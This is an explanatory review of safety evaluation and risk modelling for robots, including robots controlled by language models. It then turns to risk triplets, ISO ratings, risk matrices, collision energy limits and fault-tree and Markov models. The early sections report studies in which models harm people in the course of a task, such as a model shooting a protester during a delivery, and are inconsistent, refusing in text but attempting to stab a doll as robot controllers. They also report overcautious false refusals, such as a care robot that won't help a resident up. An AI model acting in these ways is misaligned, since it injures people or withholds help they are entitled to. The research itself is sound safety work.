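Sun and colleagues then ran 864 trials on the real robot. Six models that set gripper positions refused 18% of 612 trials, almost the same as in simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused every text request and GPT-6 Sol 76% of them, but neither refused any of their 201 real trials. Three models that set joint angles refused 41% of 252 trials. This difference doesn't show that joint control makes models more cautious, because the joint-angle group didn't include the two models that never refused.

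The transcripts of the real trials show four patterns:

1. In *perceptual uncertainty*, the model is unsure what an object is, and its decision depends on that doubt. Of 69 refusals of the doll task before the robot moved, 35 rested on the possibility that the doll was a real infant.
2. In *perception failure*, the most common pattern, the model misidentifies the object. GPT-6 Sol never recognised the doll as a doll, and sometimes called it a bag.
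3. In *reasoning failure*, the model names the object but doesn't work out what will happen. In 174 trials in which a model agreed to heat a pressurised can, it never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability.
4. In *alignment failure*, the model identifies the object, understands the action and goes ahead. GPT-5.6 Sol did this with the doll in three attempts.

The alignment failures are the most disturbing to read about but also the most open to dispute, because stabbing a doll injures nobody. Sun and colleagues accept this and base their argument on inconsistency. In text, GPT-5.6 Sol always refused to stab the doll, but in simulation, given the same list of objects, it tried to every time.

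The paper also lists several limitations. Each task had only one wording, and each combination of model, task and interface had few trials. Another language model labelled the simulated trials. Models may refuse more often when they recognise a test, so the true refusal rates could be even lower.

*Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap across 91 hazardous household scenes. Ten of twelve vision-language models judged more than 87% of the instructions risky when asked directly. When the same models controlled a simulated robot, only two refused in more than 70% of trials. Models refused least often, in 18% of trials, when the request was ordinary and only the image showed the hazard. They refused in 37% when only the wording revealed it. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also found that Claude models behaved much better in writing than as robot controllers.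 The gap therefore isn't specific to RoboHarm's five tasks, but its size varies with the scenes and the wording.

### What a refusal rate misses

A robot can harm someone even when none of its instructions warrant refusal. *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) asked models to deliver a package with a simulated robot that also had a gun. In 21 of 30 runs, GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the entrance. Refusing the delivery would have been strange, so a refusal rate would not be a useful measure of this behaviour.

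A robot can also have a high refusal rate because it refuses requests it should accept, as when a care robot won't help a resident out of a chair. In *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*, Xie, Rice and Correll (2025) tested safeguards on models that generate forceful robot motions. The safeguards reduced harmful contact with people's bodies, but also helpful contact.

To detect this problem, Chang and colleagues include 12 safe scenes that require similar actions, such as closing a microwave when no cat is in the way of the door. Refusing to act in these scenes is a false refusal. The scenes also show whether a model that causes no harm in the dangerous version can do the task at all.

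### Does potential harm count as harm?

Researchers disagree about how to label a trial in which something dangerous happens but nobody gets hurt. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counts potential harm as harm, so carrying a knife over a person's hand gets the same label as cutting the hand. Chang and colleagues have little choice but to do the same, because their simulator doesn't model fire or heat. They count a tissue box resting on a lit burner as harm, whether or not it would have caught fire.

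Suppose a robot carries a knife over someone's hand in 20 of 100 trials and drops one knife in every 100 it carries. Counting potential harm gives a harm rate of 20%. Counting only cuts would probably give 0%, because the expected number of knives dropped over a hand is 0.2. The 20% is much more useful to a developer who wants to stop this behaviour, but anyone who reads it as an injury rate overestimates the danger at least a hundredfold. Counting dangerous positions and injuries separately would serve both the developer and readers who want the injury rate.

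*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) records three stages: the robot approaches the object (an attempt), reaches a position from which harm is imminent (a commit) and completes the harmful action. In a dangerous task involving a power outlet, the policy NORA completed the action in 34% of trials and VLA-Adapter in 37%. But NORA reached the commit stage in 62% of trials, compared with 48% for VLA-Adapter. Which policy looks more dangerous therefore depends on whether harm is counted from the commit stage or only at completion.

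### Does standing still count as refusing?

A language model can give a reason for stopping, so Chang and colleagues count its refusal as safe only if the stated reason is a hazard. If it stops because it can't find the object, they record a failure. A vision-language-action model (VLA) outputs only motions, so for VLAs they record inaction, defined as the gripper staying within 3 cm of its starting point and touching nothing.

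The original OpenVLA stood still in 4.4% of the hazardous trials and was the only VLA to do so. It also completed none of the safe scenes, so its inaction is better explained by inability than by caution.

Zhu and colleagues use a more generous rule for instructions that a robot should refuse, counting any trial without harm as a safe success. A robot that reaches for a phone to drop it in water, but can't pick it up, can get the same label as one that declines, unless the attempt itself counts as potential harm. In their tests with unexpected events, a robot that never grasps anything is instead labelled "safe incomplete".

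The generous rule is reasonable for the phone's owner, because the phone stays dry either way, but it is a poor guide to what the robot will do after an upgrade. Fan and colleagues checked whether inaction had inflated their safety rates. In 70 of 81 combinations of policy and task suite, they found no safe failures in which the robot had touched nothing. In the rest, the share of such failures was at most 7.2%.

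### Should hazard rates depend on ability?

HazardArena objects to *unconditional* hazard rates, which divide the number of harmful trials by the number of all trials, because they make an incompetent policy look safe. It therefore pairs each safe scene with a dangerous one that requires the same movements, and trains the policies only on the safe scenes.

In the outlet task, π₀ succeeded in 47% of the safe trials and completed the dangerous action in 44% of the dangerous trials. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 12% and 11%. π₀ is four times as dangerous by the unconditional rate. However, dividing each policy's rate of dangerous completions by its success rate in the safe scene gives 94% for π₀ and 92% for OpenVLA-OFT, so there is little sign that either policy detects the danger.

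Another way to account for ability is to leave out the failed trials. The last column of the table does this for Chang and colleagues' results, giving harm as a share of the trials that ended in either harm or a safe refusal.

| Model | Safe refusal | Failed | Harm | Harm, leaving out failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 72.2% | 1.8% | 26.0% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.8% | 4.0% | 39.2% | 41% |
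| Kimi K3 | 7.0% | 25.6% | 67.4% | 91% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0% | 83.5% | 16.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 3.3% | 93.8% | 2.9% | 47% |

Gemma causes less harm than Fable overall, but it never refuses. Qwen has by far the lowest overall harm rate, but its 47% harm rate excluding failures rests on only 17 trials, 8 of which ended in harm. Such conditional rates are least certain for the models that fail most often, which are the ones they are supposed to correct for. Excluding failures also assumes that the failed trials would have split between harm and refusal in the same proportion as the others, which nobody can check.

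There is also a good argument for keeping the unconditional rate, because a family living with a clumsy robot can be harmed by its failures too. A risk model therefore needs the probability of harm per instruction. But Chang and colleagues' harm rate covers only the harm each scene is designed to test. If a robot told to put a knife on a baby dropped it on the kitten instead, the attempt would count as a failure rather than as harm.

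The unconditional rate can also become outdated when the robot improves. Chang and colleagues trained π₀.₅ further on demonstrations without hazards. Afterwards, it completed more of the safe scenes, and its harm rate in the dangerous scenes rose from 19.0% to 34.6%.

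## Risk as a quantity: scenario, likelihood and severity

A harm rate counts a bruise and a death as one harm each, so a risk estimate also needs severity. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, turn the risk analyst's three questions (what can happen, how likely it is and how bad it would be) into a widely used definition. Each set of answers is a *triplet*, with sᵢ as a scenario, pᵢ as its probability and xᵢ as the damage. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

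R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

For a hospital's delivery robot, one triplet might be that the robot turns a corner and knocks over a patient with a walking frame (s), that this has a 1 in 500 chance of happening in a year (p), and that the patient breaks a hip (x). The scenario is a category, because the robot could hit the patient at many speeds and angles. Kaplan and Garrick add a last category for everything nobody has thought of, and give that a probability too. That probability is hard to choose for a robot with a learned policy.

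Kaplan and Garrick also separate probability from frequency. A frequency is the result of repeated trials, like a success rate, while a probability expresses how confident someone is, given what they know. Two people can therefore assign different risks to the same act. In their example, a man would have said that reaching into his mailbox was safe, but anyone who knew there was a rattlesnake inside would have disagreed.

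### Expected loss and the worst years

Analysts often reduce the list of triplets to an *expected loss*, the sum of each probability times its damage, Σ pᵢxᵢ. Kaplan and Garrick object that this equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance.

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two robots. Robot A bruises an average of 20 people a year, and the hospital counts each bruise as a loss of £500. Robot B never bruises anyone but has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing someone, which the hospital counts as a loss of £10 million. Both robots have an expected loss of £10,000 a year.

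An *exceedance curve* shows the difference by giving the probability that the loss will reach at least a given size. To draw one, an analyst ranks the scenarios by damage and adds up their probabilities, starting from the worst. The table gives points on both robots' curves, assuming that Robot A's bruises occur independently and at a steady average rate.

| Loss in a year | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
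| At least £5,000 | 99.5% | 0.1% |
| At least £10,000 | 53% | 0.1% |
| At least £15,000 | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| At least £20,000 | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| At least £10 million | practically 0 | 0.1% |

*Conditional value at risk*, a measure from finance, summarises the far end of the curve. At the 99% level, it is the average loss over the worst 1% of years. In 1,000 typical years with Robot B, the worst ten include one year with a death, valued at £10 million, and nine with no loss, so the average is £1 million. Robot A's worst 1% of years average about 33 bruises, or £16,500, which makes Robot B about 60 times as bad by this measure.

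*Value at risk*, a simpler measure, is the level that annual losses stay at or below in 99% of years. It is £15,500 for Robot A and zero for Robot B, so a hospital that used it would choose Robot B, the one that can kill someone.

Conditional value at risk is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. If Robot B's true chance of killing someone is 1 in 10,000, its conditional value at risk falls to £100,000. No hospital could tell from its own records which of the two probabilities was right. Kaplan and Garrick therefore recommend using a family of curves to show how uncertain the analyst is about the probabilities.

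The hospital also had to assign a monetary value to a death. If that value were £5 million, Robot B would have the lower expected loss. Kaplan and Garrick avoid converting deaths to money by giving each kind of damage its own axis. One of their tables, for trains carrying spent nuclear fuel, gives the probability that at least a certain number of people receive at least a certain dose of radiation.

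### Ratings in place of probabilities

Machine builders rarely have such probabilities, but they still have to assess risk. European law requires a risk assessment for every machine, and a regulation that applies from 20 January 2027 adds rules for autonomous machines, according to the university course text *Machine Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026). The standard ISO 12100 gives the general method. Under this standard, risk depends on the severity of the harm and its probability, which in turn depends on people's exposure, the chance of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding the harm, according to IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers.

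ISO 13849, which covers the safety-related parts of control systems, turns three of these into choices between two ratings:

- **Severity:** S1 if the injury heals, S2 if it is irreversible or fatal.
- **Exposure:** F1 if people are rarely and briefly in the danger zone, F2 if they are there often or for long, for instance more than once every 15 minutes.
- **Avoidance:** P1 if a person can get out of the way under certain conditions, P2 if they hardly can.

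The ratings lead to a *performance level*, from a to e, for each safety function, such as stopping the robot when something is in its path. Each level permits a range of failure rates, which Lundteigen lists for the 2023 edition.

| Performance level | Ratings that require it | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| a | S1 F1 P1 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| b | S1 F1 P2, or S1 F2 P1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
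| c | S1 F2 P2, or S2 F1 P1 | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| d | S2 F1 P2, or S2 F2 P1 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| e | S2 F2 P2 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

IFA rates the risk that an autonomous transport vehicle will run into someone:

1. The safety function is to stop the vehicle when it approaches an obstacle.
2. The vehicle may carry a load of several tonnes, so a collision at full speed would probably cause irreversible injury. The severity is S2.
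3. People can walk freely along its routes and are likely to be in its way more than once every 15 minutes. The exposure is F2.
4. It travels at only 3 to 5 km/h, so a pedestrian can usually step aside. The avoidance rating is P1.
5. S2, F2 and P1 together require level d.

ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, requires at least the same level for brake control, according to the testing company TÜV Rheinland (2021). The standard covers autonomous mobile robots (ISO, 2023).

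If the same vehicle worked in a hospital, an assessor could reasonably choose P2 in step 4, because a patient with a walking frame can't step aside quickly. That would require level e, which permits a tenth of the failure rate.

A vehicle at the weaker end of level d, running 5,000 hours a year, would have a dangerous failure of its stopping function about once in 200 years. A fleet of 1,000 such vehicles would have about five a year. At the stronger end of level d, the fleet would have about one every two years. A failure injures someone only if a person is in the way at the time and doesn't move.

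ISO 13849's ratings do not account for how often the vehicle would drive at someone if nothing stopped it. A policy that steers well 99% of the time therefore needs the same performance level as one that does so 90% of the time. This is reasonable because the stopping function has to work whatever the policy does. But the failure rate covers only faults in the control system, so it does not reflect the risk from a scanner that works as designed but is mounted too high to detect a patient's outstretched foot.

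Assessors also use ratings to judge whether safeguards are good enough. Belzile, Wanang-Siyapdjie and colleagues (2025), in *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment*, rated 20 hazards of a small wheeled robot on a Montreal building site. They added a fourth rating, for the likelihood of the event, and combined all four into an index from 1 to 6. The risk that the robot would startle a worker and make them trip scored 6. A warning sound or a small flag on the robot lowered the score to 1. With safeguards in place, 18 of the 20 hazards scored 1 and the other two scored 2.

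The scores in the second set are estimates of what the safeguards would achieve, not counts of accidents. Belzile and colleagues also lowered the severity of a collision from serious to slight after adding obstacle sensors and a safety distance. That is plausible if the robot brakes before it hits someone, but a sensor that just makes collisions rarer should change only their likelihood.

### What risk matrices lose

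A *risk matrix* is a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Each cell has a risk level, such as low, medium or high. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, pointed out that many organisations used matrices although little research had tested whether they improve decisions. He argued that matrices can give very different risks the same rating and can even rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

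*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats one of Cox's examples, based on a matrix from a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both get the highest likelihood rating, but the small spills are rated negligible in severity, so the first leak is a medium risk and the second a high one. In a week, however, the first leak loses 840 ounces (52.5 pounds), more than five times as much as the second.

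Reversals are a particular danger when the most severe harms are also the rarest. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain Cox's argument with a matrix of four cells. Suppose frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 is high. A hazard that is low on both scales is a low risk, and one that is high on only one scale is a medium risk. Now suppose that every hazard's frequency is 0.75 minus its severity:

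- A hazard with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 has a risk of 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. The matrix rates it low.
- A hazard with severity 0.7 and frequency 0.05 has a risk of 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. The matrix rates it medium.

The "medium" risk is a quarter of the "low" one. With these numbers, every medium hazard has a smaller risk than every low one, so anyone who uses the matrix to choose the larger of the two will always be wrong and would do better choosing at random. Safeguards tend to produce this kind of pattern, because people work hardest to prevent the worst accidents.

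Vatanpour and colleagues tested the argument on 12 infections that blood transfusions can spread, using Canadian data. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), but the matrix still ranked the real infections sensibly. A reversal appeared only when the researchers added artificial points based on a curve fitted to the real data. The real data did show the loss of resolution, since the low category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. ISO 13849's severity rating is similarly coarse, with S2 covering both a lost finger and a death.

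Some methods also add or multiply the ratings. Krisper objects that ratings only put things in order, so the results have no defined meaning. A review of 30 petroleum-industry papers, summarised by the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE), found that rankings can reverse when the scoring convention changes. For example, on scales where 5 is worst, a hazard with likelihood 5 and severity 1 scores 5 × 1 = 5, and one with likelihood 2 and severity 3 scores 2 × 3 = 6, so the second ranks as worse. If 1 is worst instead, the same hazards score 1 × 5 = 5 and 4 × 3 = 12, and the first ranks as worse because a lower score now means a higher risk.

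A risk score between 0 and 1 can be mistaken for a probability. *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (Katranis, Plahl and colleagues, 2025) starts from Kaplan and Garrick's triplets but replaces the probabilities with indicators from 0 to 1. The indicators cover the person's distance from a robot arm, the arm's velocity, and whether the person is facing it. The score is a weighted average of these, with the last counting double. If a person is within the minimum safe distance and the velocity indicator is 0.55, the score is 0.39 when they face the arm and 0.89 when they look away. The increase could be a useful warning signal, but it doesn't mean that an injury is 2.3 times as likely.

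Practitioners defend matrices mainly as a way to organise a discussion. Julian Talbot (2018) writes that the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating, and that a matrix helps a workshop stay on track and focus on the highest risks. In a reply to Cox, he adds that Cox's paper defines its consequences poorly and lacks proper descriptions of likelihood. The fuel example partly supports him, because rating the fuel lost per week instead of per spill would have avoided the reversal. Vatanpour and colleagues accept Cox's criticism but know of no good alternative when data are missing. They recommend using matrices to inform decisions rather than to make them.

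This defence works better for a workshop than for ISO 13849, where the ratings determine the failure rate a designer must achieve. Ratings also have large consequences in ISO 26262, the car industry's equivalent. Krisper estimates that moving a borderline hazard from its strictest level to the next one down halves the development effort.

Krisper proposes replacing risk matrices with ranges that analysts estimate and then use to simulate possible losses. Kaplan and Garrick answered the complaint about missing data in 1981, arguing that people need probabilities precisely when data is lacking, because a probability can express partial knowledge. A team that can't decide between "rare" and "unlikely" can still write "between once in 10 years and once in 1,000 years", which also shows how little the team knows.

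### How fast a robot may hit someone

For blunt contact with a robot, engineers can replace the severity rating with a physical limit. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, gives maximum forces and pressures for different parts of the body. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporates the specification's requirements for robots that work alongside people.

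Limits on both force and pressure are necessary because the same force can be harmless or painful depending on the contact area. A push of 140 newtons (N) produces a pressure of 2.8 N/cm² through a 50 cm² pad, but 280 N/cm² through a 0.5 cm² corner. The pressure limits come from tests of the pressure at which healthy adults begin to feel pain.

To convert a force limit into a speed, the specification treats the body part as a spring of stiffness k. With F as the maximum force and v as the relative speed, the permitted contact energy is:

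E = F² / 2k = ½μv²

Here μ combines the effective masses of the body part, m_H, and the robot, m_R:

μ = 1 / (1/m_H + 1/m_R)

The robot's effective mass is its load plus half the mass of its moving parts, so an arm with 10 kg of moving parts and a 1 kg load counts as 6 kg. The chest counts as 40 kg, which makes the reduced mass of the two, μ, about 5.2 kg. The chest's limit is 140 N for a steady push and twice that, 280 N, for a brief impact. With a stiffness of 25,000 N per metre, the permitted energy is 280² / 50,000, or about 1.57 joules (J). The arm may therefore hit the chest at up to √(2 × 1.57 / 5.2), or about 0.78 metres per second.

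In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) applied energy limits to an unfenced two-armed robot that soldered motor cables in a Korean factory. When someone came close, the robot slowed to 70% of its normal speed. At that speed, the kinetic energy of its more energetic arm peaked at 0.295 J. This is below the limits of 0.49 J for a hand and 1.60 J for the chest, but 2.7 times the 0.11 J limit for the face. Since kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, the robot would have to slow to 70% × √(0.11/0.295), or about 43% of its normal speed, to meet the face limit.

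Kim and colleagues left the face out of their assessment because the robot works below head height. But a worker who bends down to pick up a dropped screw could bring their face within the robot's reach. The researchers describe the safety monitor as a prototype rather than a certified system.

The robot can also stop before it touches anyone. Kim and colleagues calculate the distance this requires, S, by adding up what the robot and the person cover before the robot is at a standstill:

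S = b + v_r t_r + v_h(t_r + t_s) + u

The person approaches at speed v_h and the robot moves at v_r. The robot takes t_r to react and t_s to stop, and covers a distance b while braking. The last term, u, combines a safety margin with the uncertainties in the positions of the robot and the person. For a person walking at 1.6 m/s and a robot moving at 0.5 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a stopping time of 0.3 seconds, a braking distance of 8 cm and a u of 20 cm, the formula gives a distance of 0.97 metres. In a replay of the factory data, stopping zones based on this formula added 11% to production time.

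### Sharp tools, hot tools and falls

Contact limits cover bumps and squeezes, but a robot can injure someone in other ways. One arm of the factory robot holds a soldering iron. Kim and colleagues calculated the energy of blunt contact, which can't be used to estimate how badly the hot tip would burn a hand. A kitchen knife can cut at energies that would be harmless from a padded gripper. The limits also don't cover a kettle that the robot drops, and limits based on healthy adults may be too high for a frail care-home resident.

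A humanoid robot can also fall on someone. If it weighs 60 kg and its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, a fall releases about 530 J, more than 300 times the contact limit for the chest. Only part of that energy would reach a person underneath, but even 1% of it would be over the limit.

Falls also undermine the usual way of making a machine safe. IFA describes control systems that respond to a fault by going into a safe state, for instance by cutting the power. A robot arm bolted to the floor can stop and hold its position with brakes, but a two-legged robot that loses power may collapse. An emergency stop could therefore cause a humanoid standing over a patient to fall and injure them.

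Sárosi's list of recent research topics includes control methods that cope with falls and hardware faults. In 2025, ISO began work on ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial robots that have to balance actively. It covers only industrial use, so a care home would still need its own assessment.

Under ISO 13849, a humanoid that helps a bedridden resident would be rated S2 because it could cause irreversible injury, F2 because it works close to the resident for long periods, and P2 because the resident can't move away if it falls. A safety function that prevented such falls would need performance level e, which allows at most one dangerous failure in about 1,100 years of continuous operation.

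## Building a risk model for a robot or vehicle

Engineers use a risk model to estimate the rate of harms that may be too rare to count, such as a humanoid falling on someone in a hospital. No hospital can run the robot for 1,100 years to measure that rate, but many of the steps leading to such a fall happen often enough to count.

### From a blind corner to a broken hip

Take the delivery robot that might knock over a patient with a walking frame. With invented figures, an engineer could build its risk model in five steps:

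1. List the hazards. The robot could hit someone at a blind corner, drop its load, or trip someone while parked. The remaining steps deal with the corner.
2. Write the event sequence. The robot meets a patient at the corner, it fails to stop, the patient can't step aside, and the collision breaks a hip.
3. Attach numbers. The robot meets a patient this way 4,000 times a year and fails to stop 5 times in a million. Half of the patients can't step aside, and one collision in five breaks a hip.
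4. Combine them. The model predicts 4,000 × 0.000005 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.002 broken hips a year, or one in 500 years.
5. Vary the inputs to see which ones matter most.

The sequence in step 2 is one path through an event tree. Other paths end with the robot stopping in time or the patient stepping aside. Each probability applies only if the earlier steps have happened, so the engineer needs the share of patients who can't step aside from a robot that is failing to stop. That share may be higher than it would be for a robot that is slowing down.

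The figure of 5 in a million comes from a *fault tree*, which starts from the failure and works back to its causes. The robot fails to stop if its brakes fail, or if its scanner and its camera both miss the patient. Suppose the brakes fail 4 times in a million and each sensor misses one patient in 1,000. An AND gate multiplies the two sensor probabilities, which gives 1 in a million. An OR gate then adds the brakes, for a total of 5. (Adding is accurate enough when the probabilities are small.)

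Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of multiplication for cars in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*. The paper describes how BMW assessed its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. For a brief event, such as a car cutting in, they multiply how often it occurs by the probabilities of a wrong reaction, a collision and an injury. For a situation that lasts, such as following a lorry, they start from the share of driving time it takes up and the system's failure rate during it.

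### Networks and chains

Fault trees and event trees normally represent yes-or-no events. They can't easily express that a camera detects a little less in drizzle and much less in heavy rain, or that the same rain makes the road slippery. Werling and colleagues use trees for early estimates and then switch to *Bayesian networks*.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each variable can have many values, and a table or formula gives their probabilities for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it. Multiplying the probabilities of each variable's value gives the probability of a complete situation. If rain points to both the camera's range and the braking distance, short range and long braking distance coincide in the model more often than they would if they were independent.

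A Bayesian network is more useful when its arrows run from cause to effect. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with made-up data, in which a camera system misses 5.5% of objects overall. According to its tables, the system misses only 4.8% in bright light, so an engineer might decide to brighten the images. But bright light mostly occurs on sunny days, when the system does better anyway. In any given weather, it does slightly worse in bright light than in medium light. Brightening the images raises the share of missed objects to 5.66%, while a correction based on the causal effect lowers it to 5.39%.

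A *Markov chain* adds time to the model by describing how a system moves between states. Each state has fixed probabilities of moving to the others, regardless of how the system reached it. Unlike a tree, a chain can return to an earlier state, so it suits a robot that pauses for a person, resumes work and then meets the same person again.

### The strawberry robot

In *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025, first published at an IEEE conference in 2023), Adam, Ye and colleagues built a Markov chain for a farm robot. The robot drives along rows of strawberries at night and treats them with ultraviolet light (UVC) to control mildew. The light harms human eyes, and because the robot treats the plants every week, it may well meet workers, visitors or children.

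The hazard comes from an earlier list. A person approaches from the side while the robot is at the end of a row, and the robot detects them too late to switch off the lamp. The list rates the severity as critical and the occurrence as probable. Adam and colleagues divide the surroundings into three zones by distance from the robot:

- **Green:** more than 7 metres away, where the robot can monitor people but the light does not affect them.
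- **Yellow:** 3 to 7 metres, where someone may be approaching.
- **Red:** less than 3 metres, where harm may occur.

The model consists of three state machines, one each for the person, the robot and the detector, which move forward in steps called ticks. The person is out of range or in one of the three zones. The robot is treating a row, changing rows or pausing, and it spends about ten times as long treating rows as changing them. The detector reports nobody, a person in the green zone or a person in the yellow zone. If it reports anyone, the robot pauses.

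At each step towards the robot, the person continues with a probability that depends on their awareness of the danger. The last column is the product of the three probabilities, which is the chance that the person walks straight in when nothing stops the robot.

| Person | Enters green | Enters yellow | Enters red | All three in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate (curious and unaware) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
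| Less aware, but cautious | 70% | 70% | 50% | 24.5% |
| Aware | 50% | 50% | 30% | 7.5% |

A program called PRISM then calculates the answer to a formal question:

P = ? [F (person = in red zone ∧ robot = changing rows ∧ ticks = t)]

F means "at some point", and ∧ means "and", so the formula stands for the probability that the person is in the red zone at tick t while the robot is changing rows. The model counts this as an injury immediately, however short the exposure. PRISM works through all the possible states instead of sampling some of them, so the answer is exact for the model. Adam and colleagues also checked that the model can never reach a state with no way out.

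They compared three detectors:

| Detector | Detects in green | Detects in yellow | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or broken | 0% | 0% | none |
| Normal | 40% | 70% | 10 times |
| High-performance | 99% | 99% | 100 times |

The probability of injury exceeds 0.1 without a working detector and still exceeds 0.01 with the normal one. Greater awareness lowers the probability with every detector, but Adam and colleagues conclude that awareness alone does not make the risk acceptable. If the inputs are right, a farmer with a limited budget should therefore buy a better detector before better warning signs.

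### Measured or assumed?

None of the probabilities in either table was measured. Adam and colleagues chose the three levels of awareness and the three detectors as scenarios, assumed the 10:1 ratio, and took the zone boundaries from estimates in the earlier hazard study. The hundredfold reduction depends heavily on the assumed 99%, which nobody had demonstrated for this robot in a dark polytunnel.

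The model also leaves out how often people come near the robot, and a tick has no fixed length in seconds, so a probability of 0.1 doesn't mean one injury in ten nights. To convert this probability into a yearly risk, the farmer would need to record how many people come near the robot and how long they stay. That would take little effort, unlike measuring whether a detector misses 1% or 2% of people.

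Models of the same type of robot can define injury differently. In *Probabilistic model-checking of collaborative robots*, Guevara, Khalid and colleagues (2024) counted anyone within 7 metres of the lamp as injured, including a visitor 5 metres away whom the farm-robot model would treat as safe. They describe their work as theoretical and conclude that in some situations a robot with robust detection can still harm people who lack training. This seems less hopeful than the farm-robot results, perhaps partly because the larger danger zone leaves no yellow zone in which the detector can make up for a miss.

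They also mention that their robot moves sideways when it changes rows, and that its sensors are placed so that it can't see where it is going. The formal question in the other model is about this manoeuvre. If Adam's robot has the same sensor layout, 99% is far too high a detection rate to assume for the manoeuvre, even if the detector achieves it everywhere else.

### When safeguards fail together

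The most consequential assumption in the hospital example, and an easy one to miss, was that the scanner and the camera fail independently. The fault tree multiplied 1 in 1,000 by 1 in 1,000, which is correct only if they do.

Suppose that 5% of each sensor's misses have a cause that blinds both, such as steam from a kitchen door or a frozen computer. This is a *common-cause failure*, one cause that disables several safeguards at once. With p as the probability that a sensor misses and β as the shared fraction, the probability that both miss is:

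βp + [(1 − β)p]²

For p = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the first term is 50 in a million and the second is 0.9 in a million, so the total is about 51 in a million instead of 1. With brake failures included, the robot's chance of failing to stop rises from 5 to 55 in a million. The hospital should expect a broken hip about every 46 years rather than every 500, even though each sensor is as reliable as before.

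The shared cause also changes what the hospital should fix. If the sensors fail independently, the brakes account for four of every five failures to stop, so it makes sense to buy better brakes. With the shared cause, the sensors account for 51 of every 55 failures, so better brakes would hardly help.

Shared failures are easy to miss in testing. In 1,000 encounters, each sensor would miss about one patient, and the chance of seeing both miss the same one is about 5%. In roughly 100,000 encounters, we would expect five joint misses, compared with 0.1 if the sensors were independent. Werling and colleagues mention models that use a shared fraction like β, and warn that it is difficult to estimate from rare failures. The β of 5% in the example is a guess, as most values for a new robot would be.

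Using different kinds of sensors helps, but it doesn't guarantee that they fail independently. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of low sun, which blinds a camera but leaves radar working. But a software fault can delay the data before the system combines them, and a calibration fault can make objects appear in the wrong place while every sensor seems healthy. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) therefore recommends judging redundancy by the failure conditions it covers rather than by the number of sensors.

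The farm robot's safeguards can also fail from a common cause. According to Guevara and colleagues, their robot's warnings go off when it detects someone, so a missed detection leaves the lamp on and the person unwarned. In the model by Adam and colleagues, the person's awareness doesn't depend on whether the detector has worked. The model also treats misses in the green and yellow zones as independent, although mud on the lens would make both more likely.

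### Dependence in the BMW framework

Werling and colleagues give several examples of safeguards that look separate but are linked. Radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, can both struggle to tell a stationary object from the background. A car that loses steering control on a slippery road may plan to brake to a halt, but the slippery surface also makes braking less effective. Lorries can be hard to track because of their length, and a collision with one can cause different injuries from a collision with a car. The likelihood of harm and its severity may therefore rise together.

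Analysts account for a known common cause of failures by splitting the data according to that cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one obstacle in ten is stationary, and that radar and lidar each miss 1% of stationary obstacles and no moving ones. Each sensor then misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 overall, and multiplying these two rates gives 1 joint miss in a million. But if the sensors' misses are independent among stationary obstacles, the joint rate is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 10 in a million. Splitting the data reveals this tenfold underestimate without anyone observing a joint miss, but only if someone has thought to treat stationary obstacles separately.

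A shared cause doesn't always matter this much. In another invented example, by Gansch and colleagues, heavy traffic affects two sensors, hiding objects from the first. According to their tables, both sensors miss the same object 193 times in a million, compared with 183 if their misses were independent. The difference is small because traffic hardly changes the first sensor's overall miss rate. An arrow in a network shows that a dependency may exist, but the engineer needs data to find out how strong it is.

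The framework's worked example is a car stopped partly in the lane ahead. The figures are illustrative, since Werling and colleagues sacrificed some realism for clarity. The automated car encounters this situation once every 50 hours. If it never reacted, it would always crash, and one crash in ten would be fatal, so there would be one fatal crash every 500 hours. To stay within a limit of one fatal crash per billion hours for this scenario, the car can fail to react at most once in 2 million encounters.

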